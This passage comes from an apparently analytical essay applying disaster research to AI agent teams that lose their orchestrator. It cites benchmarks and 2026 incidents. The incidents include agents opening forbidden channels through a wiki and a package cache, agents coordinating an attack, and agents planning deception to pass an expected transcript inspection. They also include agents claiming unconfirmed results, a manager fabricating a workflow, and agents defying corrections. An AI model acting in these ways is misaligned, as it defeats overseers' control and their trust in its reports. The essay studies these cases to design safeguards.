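Weick also recommends an attitude of wisdom, by which he means being neither too confident nor too cautious about what one knows. The crew was too sure that the fire was an ordinary one. His last recommendation is respectful interaction, in which members trust each other's reports, report honestly themselves and take their own observations seriously. In the 1977 collision of two airliners at Tenerife, a copilot suspected that another plane was on the runway but said nothing when his captain began to take off without clearance. Linguists who studied that crash and another found that copilots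 softened their warnings, and research on cockpit crews suggests that captains are less likely to follow up a softened warning. A worker agent should therefore state plainly what is wrong and give its evidence.

Trust is the hardest of these conditions to transfer to AI agents. A crew that trusted Dodge would have lain down in the ashes and lived. But an attacker could easily take over a team of agents that obeyed any strange order appearing to come from its leader. Agents would need to check who sent the order, and even a genuine order should not let them exceed their permissions.

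### Three kinds of improvisation

After studying New York's response to September 11, Tricia Wachtendorf distinguished three kinds of improvisation. People may reproduce a function they have lost, as the city did when it rebuilt its emergency operations center on a pier. They may adapt a function to new conditions, as the city did when it expanded the center's mapping work. Or they may create something they had no working model for, as the boat crews did in Lower Manhattan.

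The distinction gives a way to set degrees of permission, because a team can rely less on its principals' approval the further it moves from what they approved.

| Kind of improvisation | What the workers may do | Example from the hospital |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Reproducing | Restore the function with the access they already have, and record what they did | Compare the two systems to rebuild the orchestrator's lost list of records still to copy |
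| Adapting | Try the change on one small batch, report it at once and stop at a set limit | Copy next week's appointments first |
| Creating | Prepare the new function, then wait for a person to approve it | Draft an online form for booking requests while both systems are closed |

These grades measure how new an action is, not how dangerous it is. Deleting the old records after the move may have been part of the original plan, so doing it would only reproduce a lost function, yet it could do more damage than anything else in the table. The hospital therefore needs a second condition, that workers may improvise without asking only in ways that someone can undo.

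To finish its task, an agent may also describe a new function as an adaptation. To make this harder, the agent has to name the approved function it is restoring or changing, and the software blocks any step that requires access the team did not have before the failure. The block is more reliable because it does not depend on the agent's description.

Within these limits, the workers can handle the failing disks better. They reopen the old system, as the manager decided, but also save every new booking to the backup server. They test this on the first few bookings and report the change to the manager and the supplier. Without the second copy, a disk failure after three hours could erase up to 360 new bookings, and patients would turn up for appointments the hospital had no record of.

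The workers are still not allowed to open the new system, even if they think it would be safer, because the hospital reserved that decision for the duty manager. If the disks fail at two in the morning, the workers can only post a notice with a telephone number and keep trying to reach the manager. Leaving the decision with a person means the hospital loses bookings until someone answers.

### Disaster research applied to AI agents

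Two incidents in 2026 show how AI agents improvise when nobody has planned for it. OpenAI agents doing web research wrote messages to each other on a dormant programming wiki. In a separate cybersecurity evaluation, agents that were supposed to be isolated communicated through a shared cache of software packages, and about 700 of them attacked another company. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) compares both incidents with research on disasters. Simon works at Microsoft Security and previously studied how people used Twitter and WhatsApp during attacks and kidnappings.

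Simon takes behavior that investigators had already documented and asks which concept from disaster research describes it. A concept is worth borrowing only if it adds something to the statement that agents cooperated on a task. A match counts for less if it appears in only one incident or if the behavior was rare.

| Concept | Wiki | Package cache |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Convergence on a channel that is available | About 17,000 edits under more than 3,700 names | More than 50 agents within hours, about 1,200 in all |
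| An improvised channel | An old editing feature | Directory names used as messages |
| An emergent group with its own hierarchy | A group formed, but no roles are on record | One agent came to direct hundreds of others for a time |
| Helping others at one's own cost | Not documented | Some agents risked ending their own runs to give others information |

The hierarchy is probably the most informative match, because nobody had assigned the agents roles. The last row is a weaker match, because the "cost" was a risk to an agent's own task and, as Simon acknowledges, a model's account of its motives may not reflect what produced its behavior.

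Simon sets out other limits. OpenAI has not released the full transcripts of the larger incident. It could redact the investigators' report, and it let them quote only thirty excerpts of the agents' reasoning verbatim. The investigators relied on automated analysis that may have overstated how well the agents coordinated. The two incidents also share a developer, so they are not independent tests. Simon therefore presents the comparison as an interpretation, not a measurement.

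The cause of the resemblance is also uncertain. Language models learn from forums, wikis and other records of people organizing themselves, so they may be recombining human habits. OpenAI attributes the behavior to a tendency to open unauthorized channels that generalized from the models' training in multi-agent work. If so, different training could produce agents that behave much less like a crowd in a disaster, and the human research would be a poor guide to them.

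A more basic problem with using these incidents to support improvisation is that OpenAI had isolated its agents on purpose. People in an earthquake lose their telephones by accident, and nobody minds if they find another way to talk. Simon's closer parallel is an Israeli kidnapping case in which the public used WhatsApp to get around a military gag order. The incidents are good evidence that agents can organize themselves, but in both incidents the agents did so by crossing a limit. Simon likewise separates how well a group coordinates from whether its actions are authorized.

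Under the graded permission, the messages in the package cache would count as a new function because the agents had no channel to restore, so they would have had to ask first. However, an agent may not be able to tell a broken channel from a forbidden one, so principals need to say which restrictions are deliberate. If the principals have not done so, agents should assume that they may not open a channel they never had.

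### Where the comparison with people breaks down

The sixteen people at Mann Gulch had different experience, and only one of them thought of the escape fire. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and for the same reason they may all miss the same solution. Suppose each member of a team of sixteen has a 5% chance of finding a way out. If they think independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

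1 − 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 0.56,

or 56%. If they all think alike, it stays at 5%. A team that has to improvise therefore has the same reason as a voting team to mix different models.

People who improvise also expect to answer for it, as Lieutenant Day did on September 11. Agents have nothing similar to lose, so their principals need some other restraint, such as permissions that expire or a person who can undo the agents' actions.

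The hospital's six workers can copy 900 records a minute, so a small error in an adaptation could spoil hundreds of them before anyone reads the first report. The limit on an adaptation should therefore be a number of records rather than a length of time.

Agents from different developers may lack anything like the ties and traditions that the boat crews shared. Copies of one model share the same training, and each has a fair idea of what the others can do, whereas disaster volunteers have to find this out. But that training may also have rewarded them for finishing tasks, so they could share a habit of treating limits as obstacles.

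Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, take up the general question of what agents can borrow from human organizations. They note that contracts and the balance of risk and reward shape incentives in a company, while in a system of agents a reward function does. They call an organizational principle *H* constructive if, averaged over a set of tasks, it gives a system *S* a better result on some measure *R* than a baseline principle *H*₀:

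E[*R*(*S*; *H*)] > E[*R*(*S*; *H*₀)].

If *R* counts only finished tasks, a principle that encourages agents to ignore their limits could pass the test. For a team that improvises, *R* also has to account for unauthorized actions and the harm they do.

Xian and colleagues also describe two ways of dividing work in medical systems, and the choice between them affects how much a system can improvise. Some systems give each agent a field of knowledge, such as cardiology, so they can choose experts to suit the case, much as decisions in the fire department move to whoever has the knowledge. Others divide the work into fixed steps with an agent for each, which makes errors easier to trace and rules easier to enforce. A designer who wants both flexibility and control has to trade some of one for the other or combine the two designs, as some newer systems do.

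Role switching may be harder for agents than for firefighters because, according to Xian and colleagues, agents do not stay consistently in their assigned roles over long exchanges. A worker that takes over a role should get a fresh written description of it, including what the worker may not do. Large teams will also struggle to coordinate by constant discussion. Six agents form 15 pairs that might need to talk, and sixty form 1,770.

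Adding structure as the work grows and resetting it after a failure look like the easiest of the fire department's methods to transfer, because software can do both without relying on anyone's reputation. But a reset has to start by checking the hospital's two systems again. If it starts from the workers' own notes, any mistake in those notes will carry over.

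## How agent teams perform when a leader fails or instructions conflict

The hospital could choose the best of these plans and still lose appointments if its six workers carried it out badly. Stopping in time requires them to notice that something is wrong. Continuing under a new leader requires them to pool what they know, and improvising requires them to find a new method and judge whether it works. Experiments since 2024 have tested many of these abilities, though mostly one at a time.

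Researchers usually cause the failures themselves, a method called fault injection. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of communication faults in teams of agents, explains that many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to wait for in a live system. Injection lets researchers repeat the same failure, but their findings depend on which faults they choose.

### Faults that an agent repairs and faults it misses

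In OrchestraBench, released in August 2026, Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a chain of sums in which each step used the previous result. They wrote one of five faults into the instructions and tested each fault 30 times. Then they repeated the test with the same sums presented as a loan application passing through four officers.

| Fault | Correct final answers, plain sums | Correct final answers, loan version |
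| :- | :- | :- |
| A tool fails | 100% | 70% |
| The instruction is ambiguous | 30% | 40% |
| Wrong material gets into the agent's context | 0% | 0% |
| Results from sub-agents conflict | 0% | 0% |
| The agent acts too early | 0% | 0% |

When the tool failed, the agent did the sum without it. The last three faults caused no visible failure, and the agent carried the wrong number forward. Retrying only repeated the mistake and delayed detection, because the fault was still there.

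A stronger model was not much better. On plain arithmetic problems, Opus 4.8 recovered from conflicting results in 10% of runs. Those were the only runs in which any of the three Claude models recovered from a hidden fault. But Opus handled ambiguous instructions worse than the smaller Sonnet and Haiku models.

Damage also spread further in longer chains. Excluding tool failures, one fault spoiled an average of 0.9 later steps in a chain of three and 4.7 in a chain of seven. This is partly because every step in the task needs the number from the step before it, but plenty of real work has the same structure. If one of the hospital's workers misreads the clinic codes, every worker that uses its list inherits the error.

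The most useful result for a team that has to reorganize comes from a follow-up test in which Chen and colleagues gave the agent permission to correct the faulty step. When they also gave it the correct value from the previous step, it recovered in 67% of runs. Without that value it recovered in 8%, about the same as with no permission. Permission made almost no difference unless the agent also had something reliable to compare its work with. In the hospital, the reliable reference could be a count of appointments per clinic, saved before the move in a place the orchestrator cannot change.

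In OrchestraBench, a simple program that sorted tasks by keywords and labels got all ten wrong when the labels were misleading or missing, while Sonnet 4.6 got all ten right. A basic text-matching program that read the full task descriptions also got all ten right, so a backup orchestrator need not be a language model.

Chen and colleagues had a single Claude agent work through every step of a controlled chain of arithmetic, so they did not test a real team or the removal of an orchestrator. With no successes in 30 attempts, the true recovery rate could be almost 10%. The results are fairly good evidence of which faults an agent notices, but almost no evidence of what a group of agents would do next.

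### Pooling information without a leader

After an orchestrator crashes, its workers may still have all the information they need between them, but each may hold only part of it. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can combine information divided in this way. It split the data for a computing problem among a team of agents, assigned no roles, and let the agents decide whom to contact and what to share. Every agent then had to submit the answer to the whole problem. The 1,620 runs covered 30 problems, teams of 2 to 100 agents, three ways of communicating and three open models.

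On average, 36.9% of agents using DeepSeek-V3.1 submitted the right answer, compared with 16.9% for GPT-OSS-120B and 8.2% for Qwen3-Next-80B. Larger teams did worse. DeepSeek's rate fell from 61% in pairs to 18% in teams of 100.

Liu and colleagues also compared teams with a single agent that had all the data. On problems where each agent mainly needs results from its neighbors, one GPT-OSS-120B agent succeeded 73% of the time, while a team of ten splitting the same data succeeded 22% of the time, so the difficulty of the problems alone does not explain the team's failures.

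The agents organized themselves sensibly. When 20 of them had to find the largest number in a divided list, they sent nearly all their messages to Agent 0, which is the efficient arrangement, although nobody had appointed it leader. They had more trouble judging when they had enough information to answer. Liu and colleagues classified the problems in about 300 runs, some of which had more than one problem. In 37% of runs, agents answered too early. One member of a team of 100 heard from only 28 others before submitting 208, when the correct answer was 114. In 30% of runs the agents did not settle on one answer, and in 29% an agent received all the data but still calculated wrongly.

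Liu and colleagues also conclude that a leader that emerges spontaneously hurts the team on the hardest problems, because it cannot process everything the other agents send. That is plausible, but their example at this level of difficulty, sorting a divided list, does not illustrate it well. Nearly all the agents in that example wrote to nearly all the others, so the trouble looks more like too many messages across the team than an overloaded leader.

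The hospital's workers have an easier job because they only need to combine their lists of finished records. This resembles the simplest problems in Silo-Bench, where teams of five DeepSeek agents succeeded 72% of the time. A 28% chance of error is still too high for a hospital when an ordinary program could compare the two booking systems directly. The study didn't use the strongest models available, and OpenAI's agents coordinated on a far larger scale in July 2026. Newer models can probably do better, although agents can cooperate on an attack without all having the same exact answer.

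### Flat teams and managed teams

*Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) compared a hierarchy with a flat team, in which no member can order another to do anything. Such teams usually differ in several ways at once, which makes them difficult to compare, so the study varied only the manager's power to send work back for revision. The manager could do this up to twice in the hierarchy, while in the flat team it could only comment and pass the work along. Both teams had a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager, and both wrote market reports on the same 43 laptops. The study randomly assigned five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to the roles and used the same assignments for both reports on a laptop.

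The same five models then scored the reports. The flat teams' reports scored slightly higher on usefulness (4.72 out of 5, against 4.62) and clarity. The hierarchies processed 51.5% more text to produce reports of the same length. Their first drafts were much like the flat teams' reports, and the difference appeared only after the manager asked for changes. The writers typically kept almost 90% of the draft and softened its claims, so the hierarchies' final reports had 53% more words such as "may" and "could".

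A difference of a tenth of a point is small, and readers might not notice it. Two people compared 20 pairs of reports and chose the flat team's version 54% of the time, excluding ties, but they often disagreed with each other. The flat team also still had a manager, who passed the work along in a fixed order. The experiment suggests how much power a successor needs. Agachan and colleagues recommend that a failed check, such as a missing section, should trigger a revision, but a manager's opinion of the quality should not. They could not test whether a manager catches factual errors, because 85 of the 86 reports already gave every specification correctly.

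Other comparisons of flat and hierarchical teams have had mixed results. *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?* (2025) found that flat teams consistently beat hierarchies on reasoning tasks. OrgAgent, a system with separate layers for governance, execution and compliance, did better than flat teams on reading comprehension and on questions that combine several facts. Agachan and colleagues suggest that a supervisor helps when it can check an answer easily, which would explain both results.

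*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) makes the strongest claim for self-organization. It reports on 25,000 task runs with eight models and up to 256 agents. A judge model scored the quality of each answer from 0.25 to 1. The table shows the first comparison, with eight agents running on GPT-4.1-mini.

| Method | How the agents divide the work | Quality |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Coordinator | One agent assigns roles, and the rest work at the same time | 0.640 |
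| Sequential | Agents work in a fixed order, see all earlier work and choose their own roles | 0.724 |
| Broadcast | Agents announce the roles they intend to take, then decide | 0.510 |
| Shared | Agents choose at the same time, knowing only the roles from past tasks | 0.503 |

In a later test with 16 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the sequential method scored 0.875, 14% higher than the coordinator's 0.767. The gaps were similar with DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5. Dochkina concludes that developers should stop assigning roles in advance.

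But the two methods with the most freedom did worst. In the first comparison, the "shared" teams scored 21% below those with a coordinator. A team that loses its orchestrator and has no agreed procedure is more like a shared team than a sequential one. The sequential agents could also read their colleagues' finished work, which the coordinator's workers could not, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of letting agents choose their own roles. Weaker models may also need more structure. In a looser arrangement of eight agents, free choice raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score by 3.5% and lowered GLM-5's by 9.6%.

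Agents that lose their hierarchy could design a new one. *Organizational Principles Enable Collective Intelligence in Embodied AI* (2026) compares hierarchies designed by people and by language models for embodied agents, which control a real or simulated body. The human designs performed best, followed by those a model made under a critic's supervision, and then those made without a critic. The designs made without a critic were also the most uneven, with a variance of 7.48 in the number of subordinates per manager, compared with 5.08 with a critic and 1.48 in the human designs. Uneven workloads may not explain the worse results, but a team that designs its own hierarchy after a failure could easily overload one manager.

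### When a member or the manager is at fault

Hierarchical teams seem to cope best with a faulty agent. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) tested teams running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The researchers either rewrote an agent's role to make it unreliable or inserted errors into its messages. Performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchies, 10.5% in flat teams and 23.7% in chains, where each agent passes its work to the next. They attribute the hierarchies' advantage to the agent at the top, which sees several answers to the same question and can reject a bad one.

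This advantage depends on the agent at the top. When the MeshHeal experiments degraded AutoGen's manager, accuracy collapsed. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) tested four systems with GPT-4o as orchestrator and sorted their failures by hand, attributing bad planning or assignment to the orchestrator and bad use of tools to the workers. The orchestrator was responsible for most failures in all four systems, and for 79% in one that handled complex searches. The workers' share was at most 36.2%. This is a strong case for being able to replace an orchestrator, but another copy of the same model might plan just as badly.

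A team may also fail to use a sound procedure for handling problems. In *From MAS to MARS*, Bai, Ding and colleagues (2025) simulated a hospital in which a manager directed three robots. One guided staff to rooms, another collected their details and the third displayed information. In the test, a patient had arrived but the assigned health worker was unavailable. The guide robot was supposed to report this, and the manager was then to find an alternative or call a human.

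In ten runs with GPT-4o and the CrewAI framework, the manager never dealt with the problem. In five of those runs, the agents worked from written instructions that covered every robot's duties and what to do after a failure. The instructions raised the overall score from 45% to 73%, but the score for handling the problem stayed at zero. The manager also kept using tools that belonged to the robots.

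Bai and colleagues then changed how the agents communicated. The software now made the manager respond after every task, and each robot had to interpret its tool's output before reporting. In 20 runs with GPT-4o, problem handling scored 90%. The researchers had also moved from CrewAI to AutoGen, so some of the improvement may have come from the new framework. The first experiment is still a reason to worry about writing succession rules into a prompt, because the agents had a recovery procedure and did not follow it.

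The second experiment also produced a silent failure. In two of its 20 runs, the manager delegated nothing and fabricated the entire workflow.

A model with stronger reasoning brought different problems. Bai and colleagues ran the new version another 20 times with OpenAI's o3.

| Behavior | Runs with GPT-4o | Runs with o3 |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Called for a human when stuck | 5 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Departed from its prompt to follow its own logic | 4 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
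| Ignored the manager's requests for a correction | 0 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Claimed results that its tools had not confirmed | 2 of 20 | 11 of 20 |

In one run, the o3 robot reported that a substitute health worker was in a hallway, although its tool had returned only that the original worker was unreachable, and the manager accepted the report. These results come from one scripted scenario with simulated robots, and both models are now old. But o3's behavior shows that an agent can get better at asking for help without its reports becoming more reliable.

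### Whether agents follow the right instruction

OpenAI's and Anthropic's written orders of precedence can settle a conflict only if agents apply them. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, tested something similar with three agents that traded shares for a client. The team's first priority was to protect the client's money, and its second was to follow the client's initial instruction. Prices and news then turned against that instruction. The agents changed course early in only one of 12 runs, late in seven and never in the other four.

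The teams therefore usually followed the lower priority, at least for a while. The instructions may be partly to blame. One client said never to sell "under any circumstances", and the team obeyed in all three runs. A real client who had said that might be angrier about a sale than about a loss. The experiment also had only one principal, so it cannot show whose instruction the hospital's workers would follow if the manager and the supplier disagreed, even with a written ranking.

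GPT-4o asked for clarification when it received ambiguous requests on its own. Huang and colleagues then made it the first agent in a team that booked travel or traded shares, and it went ahead without asking in all four scenarios, with three runs each. Given the name Springfield, which many towns share, it picked one. In the two scenarios where later agents could also see the ambiguity, they didn't ask either. The prompts did not tell any agent to seek clarification, so an explicit instruction might have helped. Without one, being part of a team apparently made the model less likely to ask.

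Agents with incompatible instructions can also argue without reaching agreement. In another experiment, three agents had to plan a festival. One wanted a large performance at midday, when another required absolute silence. A fourth agent summarized the discussion and scored their agreement from 0 to 10. Over ten rounds, only one of three groups ever reached 8. When the fourth agent also proposed compromises, all three groups did. The improvement was large, but the agent that proposed the compromises also scored the agreement. Compromise is also little use to the hospital's workers, who cannot safely carry out half of each instruction.

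### Deference and conformity

In human teams, people sometimes follow a senior colleague against the evidence. Huang and colleagues looked for the same behavior in a chain of five agents choosing a medical treatment. The second agent recommended the plan that clinical guidelines supported. The third, playing a senior doctor with strong biases, recommended a worse one. The fourth checked the plan for safety and the fifth made the final choice.

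When the last two agents had no information about the doctor's status, the team chose the correct plan in all ten runs. In ten other runs, their prompts described the doctor as highly experienced and warned that authorities can be wrong, and the team chose the worse plan every time.

The change from no errors to ten out of ten is too large to ignore, although this was one scripted situation and the prompts pointed the agents toward the doctor's experience. If workers know that an agent is the orchestrator, or has just won an election, they may approve its plan for that reason alone. A team could reduce this risk by hiding the proposer's identity from reviewers.

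The evidence on following a majority is mixed. In one experiment, seven agents searched popular news sources and three checked specialist ones, and a final agent then decided whether a story was true. The story was false, but the final agent called it true in six of ten runs. Huang and colleagues see this as conformity to the majority, but by their own counts, more agents had judged the story false than true in four of those six runs. The final agent may have been responding to the popularity of the sources instead.

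A second experiment supports the idea better. A group had to choose whether to fix an overheating phone by slowing its processor or repairing its software. Only the repair addressed the real cause. Analysts tended to favor slowing the processor, while engineers tended to favor the repair. A moderator that started with its own preference made the final decision.

| Majority in the group | Moderator's starting preference | Final decisions that matched the majority |
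| :- | :- | :- |
| Analysts (wrong) | Slow the processor (wrong) | 2 of 4 |
| Analysts (wrong) | Repair the software (right) | 4 of 4 |
| Engineers (right) | Slow the processor (wrong) | 3 of 4 |
| Engineers (right) | Repair the software (right) | 4 of 4 |

The group adopted the majority's answer in 13 of 16 runs, whether or not it was right. In the second row, the moderator began with the right answer and abandoned it every time. A vote on whether an orchestrator has gone wrong could fail in the same way if agents hear each other's opinions first, so they should submit their votes before any discussion.

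Agents in the AI Village have shown similar behavior over a longer period. During a game in which some agents were secret saboteurs, one of them, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, admitted its role in the public chat and then denied that it had admitted it. Kozobarich reports that another agent produced the timestamped logs, but the confident denial still made the group doubt its own records. In the same game, the agents voted out a colleague that had suffered a technical failure. When a human administrator confirmed the failure the next day, they let the vote stand, and one agent recorded in its memory that the colleague had been "falsely claiming platform issues". The Village is not a controlled experiment, but the episode shows how a team could mistake a technical failure for misconduct and stick to that mistake after a person has corrected it.

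### Leaving a role or duplicating one

Agents that have to wait may take on another agent's work. Huang and colleagues simulated a warehouse in which one agent picked items from shelves and another packed them. The packer worked faster, so it often had nothing to do, and it lost points for every second it was idle. With GPT-4o-mini, the packer kept to its role in all ten runs. With the more capable Gemini 2.5 Flash, the packer started picking items itself in nine of ten runs.

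Taking over the picker's work was not forbidden, and it might be welcome in a real warehouse. But the same tendency would be a problem in a team told to stop and wait. If training or scoring penalizes inactivity, a capable agent has a reason to find something to do, and a job title alone may not stop it.

A separate experiment measured how much agents' work overlapped when one agent divided a market research report among three workers. A judge model scored the overlap, and all 18 runs had some duplication. The average score was 3.2 when only the first agent saw the user's request and 4.3 when the workers saw it too. Most of this increase came from a task that needed only two workers, and on the clearest task the averages were identical. Sharing the whole plan with every worker would help them take over each other's roles, but these results suggest it may also lead to some duplicated work,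 especially when there are more workers than the job needs.

### How competent each response needs agents to be

Stopping requires the least of agents, but there are good reasons not to let them decide whether to stop. In the experiments, agents missed hidden faults, went ahead with unclear requests and found other work when they lost points for waiting. Software that withdraws their permission to act when the orchestrator stops responding avoids these weaknesses. To catch a silent failure, the team or a person also needs a reliable value to check the work against, as the OrchestraBench agent did.

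Human-designed hierarchies and agents working in a fixed order performed better, which gives some support to succession rules. But the robot team ignored its written procedure, so software should enforce the important rules. PANDA and MA-Mesh already do this when agents crash. The medical experiment is also a reason to limit what a new leader can do, because other agents may defer to it even when it is wrong.

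Improvisation demands the most of agents and has the weakest evidence behind it. Agents readily find a structure that suits a problem, but the Silo-Bench teams often failed to turn the information they had shared into a correct answer. In Dochkina's experiments, self-organization worked best when strong models chose their own roles but acted in a preset order, so they were improvising within limits. The comparisons of flat and managed teams measured the quality of the work, not unauthorized actions, so they cannot show whether improvising agents would respect such limits.

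No published experiment appears to have removed or corrupted an orchestrator in the middle of a task and then compared all three responses. Dochkina comes closest to testing a mid-task removal, reporting that teams of 32 agents recovered within one step after losing their "hub", the most connected agent. But every agent in those teams was connected to every other, so the hub differed little from the rest. Each step also brought a new task, so the teams probably recovered between tasks rather than partway through one. MeshHeal's tests did corrupt a manager, but AutoGen had no way to respond.

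The missing experiment would be fairly simple to run. A team would move records between two dummy systems. Halfway through, the experimenters would either shut down the orchestrator or leave it running with a false instruction. The workers would either stop and wait, follow a succession rule, or improvise within set limits. The experimenters would record how much work each team finished, how many errors and unauthorized changes it made, and how much harm the delay caused.

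An experiment would need about 120 runs for each combination of failure and response, or 720 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 70% and 85%. Agachan and colleagues paid about 55 cents per run, so 720 runs would cost about $400, though longer tasks would cost more. Another 360 runs could test what happens when two principals disagree and the agents have a written order of precedence.

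## What rules agents make when nobody directs them

Agents, like people, soon settle on their own rules when they have to act together without a leader. Some of these rules only help the group coordinate, but others allow things that the group's principals would have refused.

### Conventions and norms

In *Collective Behavior* (1957), the sociologists Ralph Turner and Lewis Killian argued that crowds act on rules they develop during the event. When the usual rules do not cover a situation, people look to each other for a rule that does. An older theory, which the French writer Gustave Le Bon popularized in the 1890s, held that emotion spreads through a crowd like an infection and people stop thinking for themselves.

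At first people mill around, ask what has happened and pass on rumors. Somebody offers an explanation or suggests an action, sometimes just by starting it, and one suggestion gains visible support. Those who disagree often keep quiet. Others take their silence for agreement, so the crowd looks more united than it is, and anyone who holds back feels pressure to conform.

Sociologists call this emergent norm theory. Unlike the infection theory, it predicts that members will join for different reasons and that the crowd will have limits, because a norm marks what goes too far as well as what is acceptable. The theory's weakness is that an observer can find a rule to fit almost anything a crowd has done. The evidence for a norm is stronger when members state the rule, argue about it, or obey it even when it disadvantages them.

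A convention is simpler, and the philosopher David Lewis analyzed it in 1969 as a solution to a problem in which everyone wants to match everyone else and the choice itself hardly matters, such as which side of the road to drive on. A speed limit is a norm because it forbids something that some drivers want to do. Simon, who compared the OpenAI agents with crowds in disasters, uses "emergent norm" for both kinds of rule. In one of Simon's examples, people on Twitter used competing hashtags during the attack on the Westgate mall in Nairobi until responders agreed on one. The agreed hashtag was a convention. Agents that adopt a convention take nothing away from their principals, but a norm can permit or require something the principals did not authorize, in which case it is an unsanctioned norm.

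### Conventions among language models

Language models can form conventions without a leader. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery et al., 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) tested this with a naming game, usually in populations of 24 agents. In each round, the software paired two agents, and each picked a name from a list without seeing the other's choice. They gained points if the names matched and lost points if they did not. An agent could remember only its own recent rounds, and nobody told it that it belonged to a larger group.

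Whole populations nevertheless settled on a single name. A name that happens to match a few times early enters more agents' memories, so more agents choose it and it matches more often. But the winner was not always random. Ashery and colleagues also ran the game with only two names to choose from, 40 times for each pair.

| Names on offer | Usual winner | Wins in 40 runs |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Q and M | M | 40 |
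| F and J | F | 24 |
| X and Y | X | 40 |
| Alice and Bob | Alice | 40 |

F's 24 wins could easily be luck, since 40 tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven about 27% of the time. The other three results are unlikely to be luck. Some populations strongly favored one name even though their members had no preference when tested alone, so testing a single agent does not reveal which convention its group will adopt.

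After M had won, only a large enough minority of agents that always answered Q could overturn it. An attacker who controlled enough of a team could presumably change its conventions in the same way. The game shows how agents come to agree, but it had no forbidden names, so it doesn't show whether they would agree on something their principals had ruled out.

Evidence from less artificial settings is mixed. In early 2026 hundreds of thousands of agents joined Moltbook, a social network for agents only. According to Simon, one large analysis found that most agents never returned to their own threads and that most comments had no argumentative connection to what they replied to. Other studies of the site found manifestos and the beginnings of government. Simon suggests that Moltbook's agents had no task that made cooperation worthwhile, whereas the agents in the two OpenAI incidents did.

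### Two unplanned groups

The first incident began in May 2026, when agents doing timed web research started trading answers on DseWiki, a German-language programming site that people had edited only about twenty times in ten years. This continued for roughly two months, according to Fortune (2026). Simon reports that when a moderator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, agents made backup copies under names the moderator would reach last. The agents used this naming convention to protect an exchange that nobody had authorized. Volunteers soon found other sites where agents had gathered, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). The public record does not show whether anyone on the wiki took charge.

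Much more is known about the second incident, in July. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports the findings of a six-day investigation at OpenAI by researchers working for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They had about 1,300 transcripts and a message board with more than 70,000 messages and files.

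OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which an agent must use a known weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found each other. Many had impossible tasks, because the weakness in their program did not lead to the flag. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* counts 198 of the 898 tasks as never solved by any model. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a shared board.

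The agents in this incident never had an orchestrator, and their instructions were clear. Of the five controller failures, the incident most resembles the one in which there is no permitted way to do the task. It is therefore better evidence about how agents respond to an impossible order than about what workers do after the controller crashes.

The agents also misunderstood how they would be scored. Within hours they had found a shortcut to the correct flags. But after reading the paper that describes ExploitGym, they concluded that the scorer would inspect their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. Most of the group's later work went into deception meant to pass that inspection. OpenAI's version of the test did not include one, so the agents could have submitted the flags and received full marks.

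Wijk and colleagues used AI agents for most of the reading and sometimes took a while to catch their errors. These AI reviewers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5% of the agents under investigation, and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI's redactions, apart from the omissions they mark, removed nothing important to their conclusions. The messages they quote are stronger evidence than their impressions of how sophisticated the group of agents was.

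### From the founder to a successor

The main message board began when an agent with an impossible task posted a request for help where other agents could see it. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. About ten hours after the first message, a newcomer with the same task and a much larger remaining budget for its run introduced itself and asked for the first agent's notes. The first agent sent a file of its findings and current projects, reasoning that the newcomer "can take over research". The newcomer learned from the notes that it did not need to repeat one of the first agent's searches.

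This was a competent handover, much like the briefing an outgoing commander gives under the Incident Command System. But nobody had elected the successor or given it authority. The founder also passed on its mistake about the scorer as fact. A Raft election would not have prevented this, because Raft checks that a new leader's record is complete but cannot check whether it is true.

The successor sent out hundreds of assignments rather than do everything itself. Agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work through this chain. With such a small sample, the true share could be from about 15% to 50%.

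The successor never ran the whole group. It sent about 20% of all assignments on July 9 and only about 5% by July 11, when other coordinators had become more active. Most messages did not assign anything. An automatic sort put about 37,000 under sharing information or ideas and 3,800 under coordination. This looks more like what Dynes and Aguirre call coordination by feedback than coordination by plan, though there was also a partial chain of command.

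### Owners, holds and vetoes

The agents also developed rules for the files and machines they shared.

| Rule | What it did | Kind of rule |
| :- | :- | :- |
| A common prefix | Put messages at the top of the list | Convention |
| Mailbox | Collected the replies to one agent | Convention |
| Owner | Made one agent responsible for a shared item | Norm |
| HOLD | Asked other agents to wait or leave something alone | Norm |
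| VETO and STOP | Told an agent not to go ahead, or to stop | Norm |
| GO | Told a waiting agent to proceed | Norm |

The first mailbox, created on the evening of July 9, never received a message. About five hours later another agent apparently had the same idea, because the main list had become too long, and others then copied it. An agent gives up nothing by using a mailbox, but one that obeys a HOLD has to wait, sometimes when it could be working on its own task.

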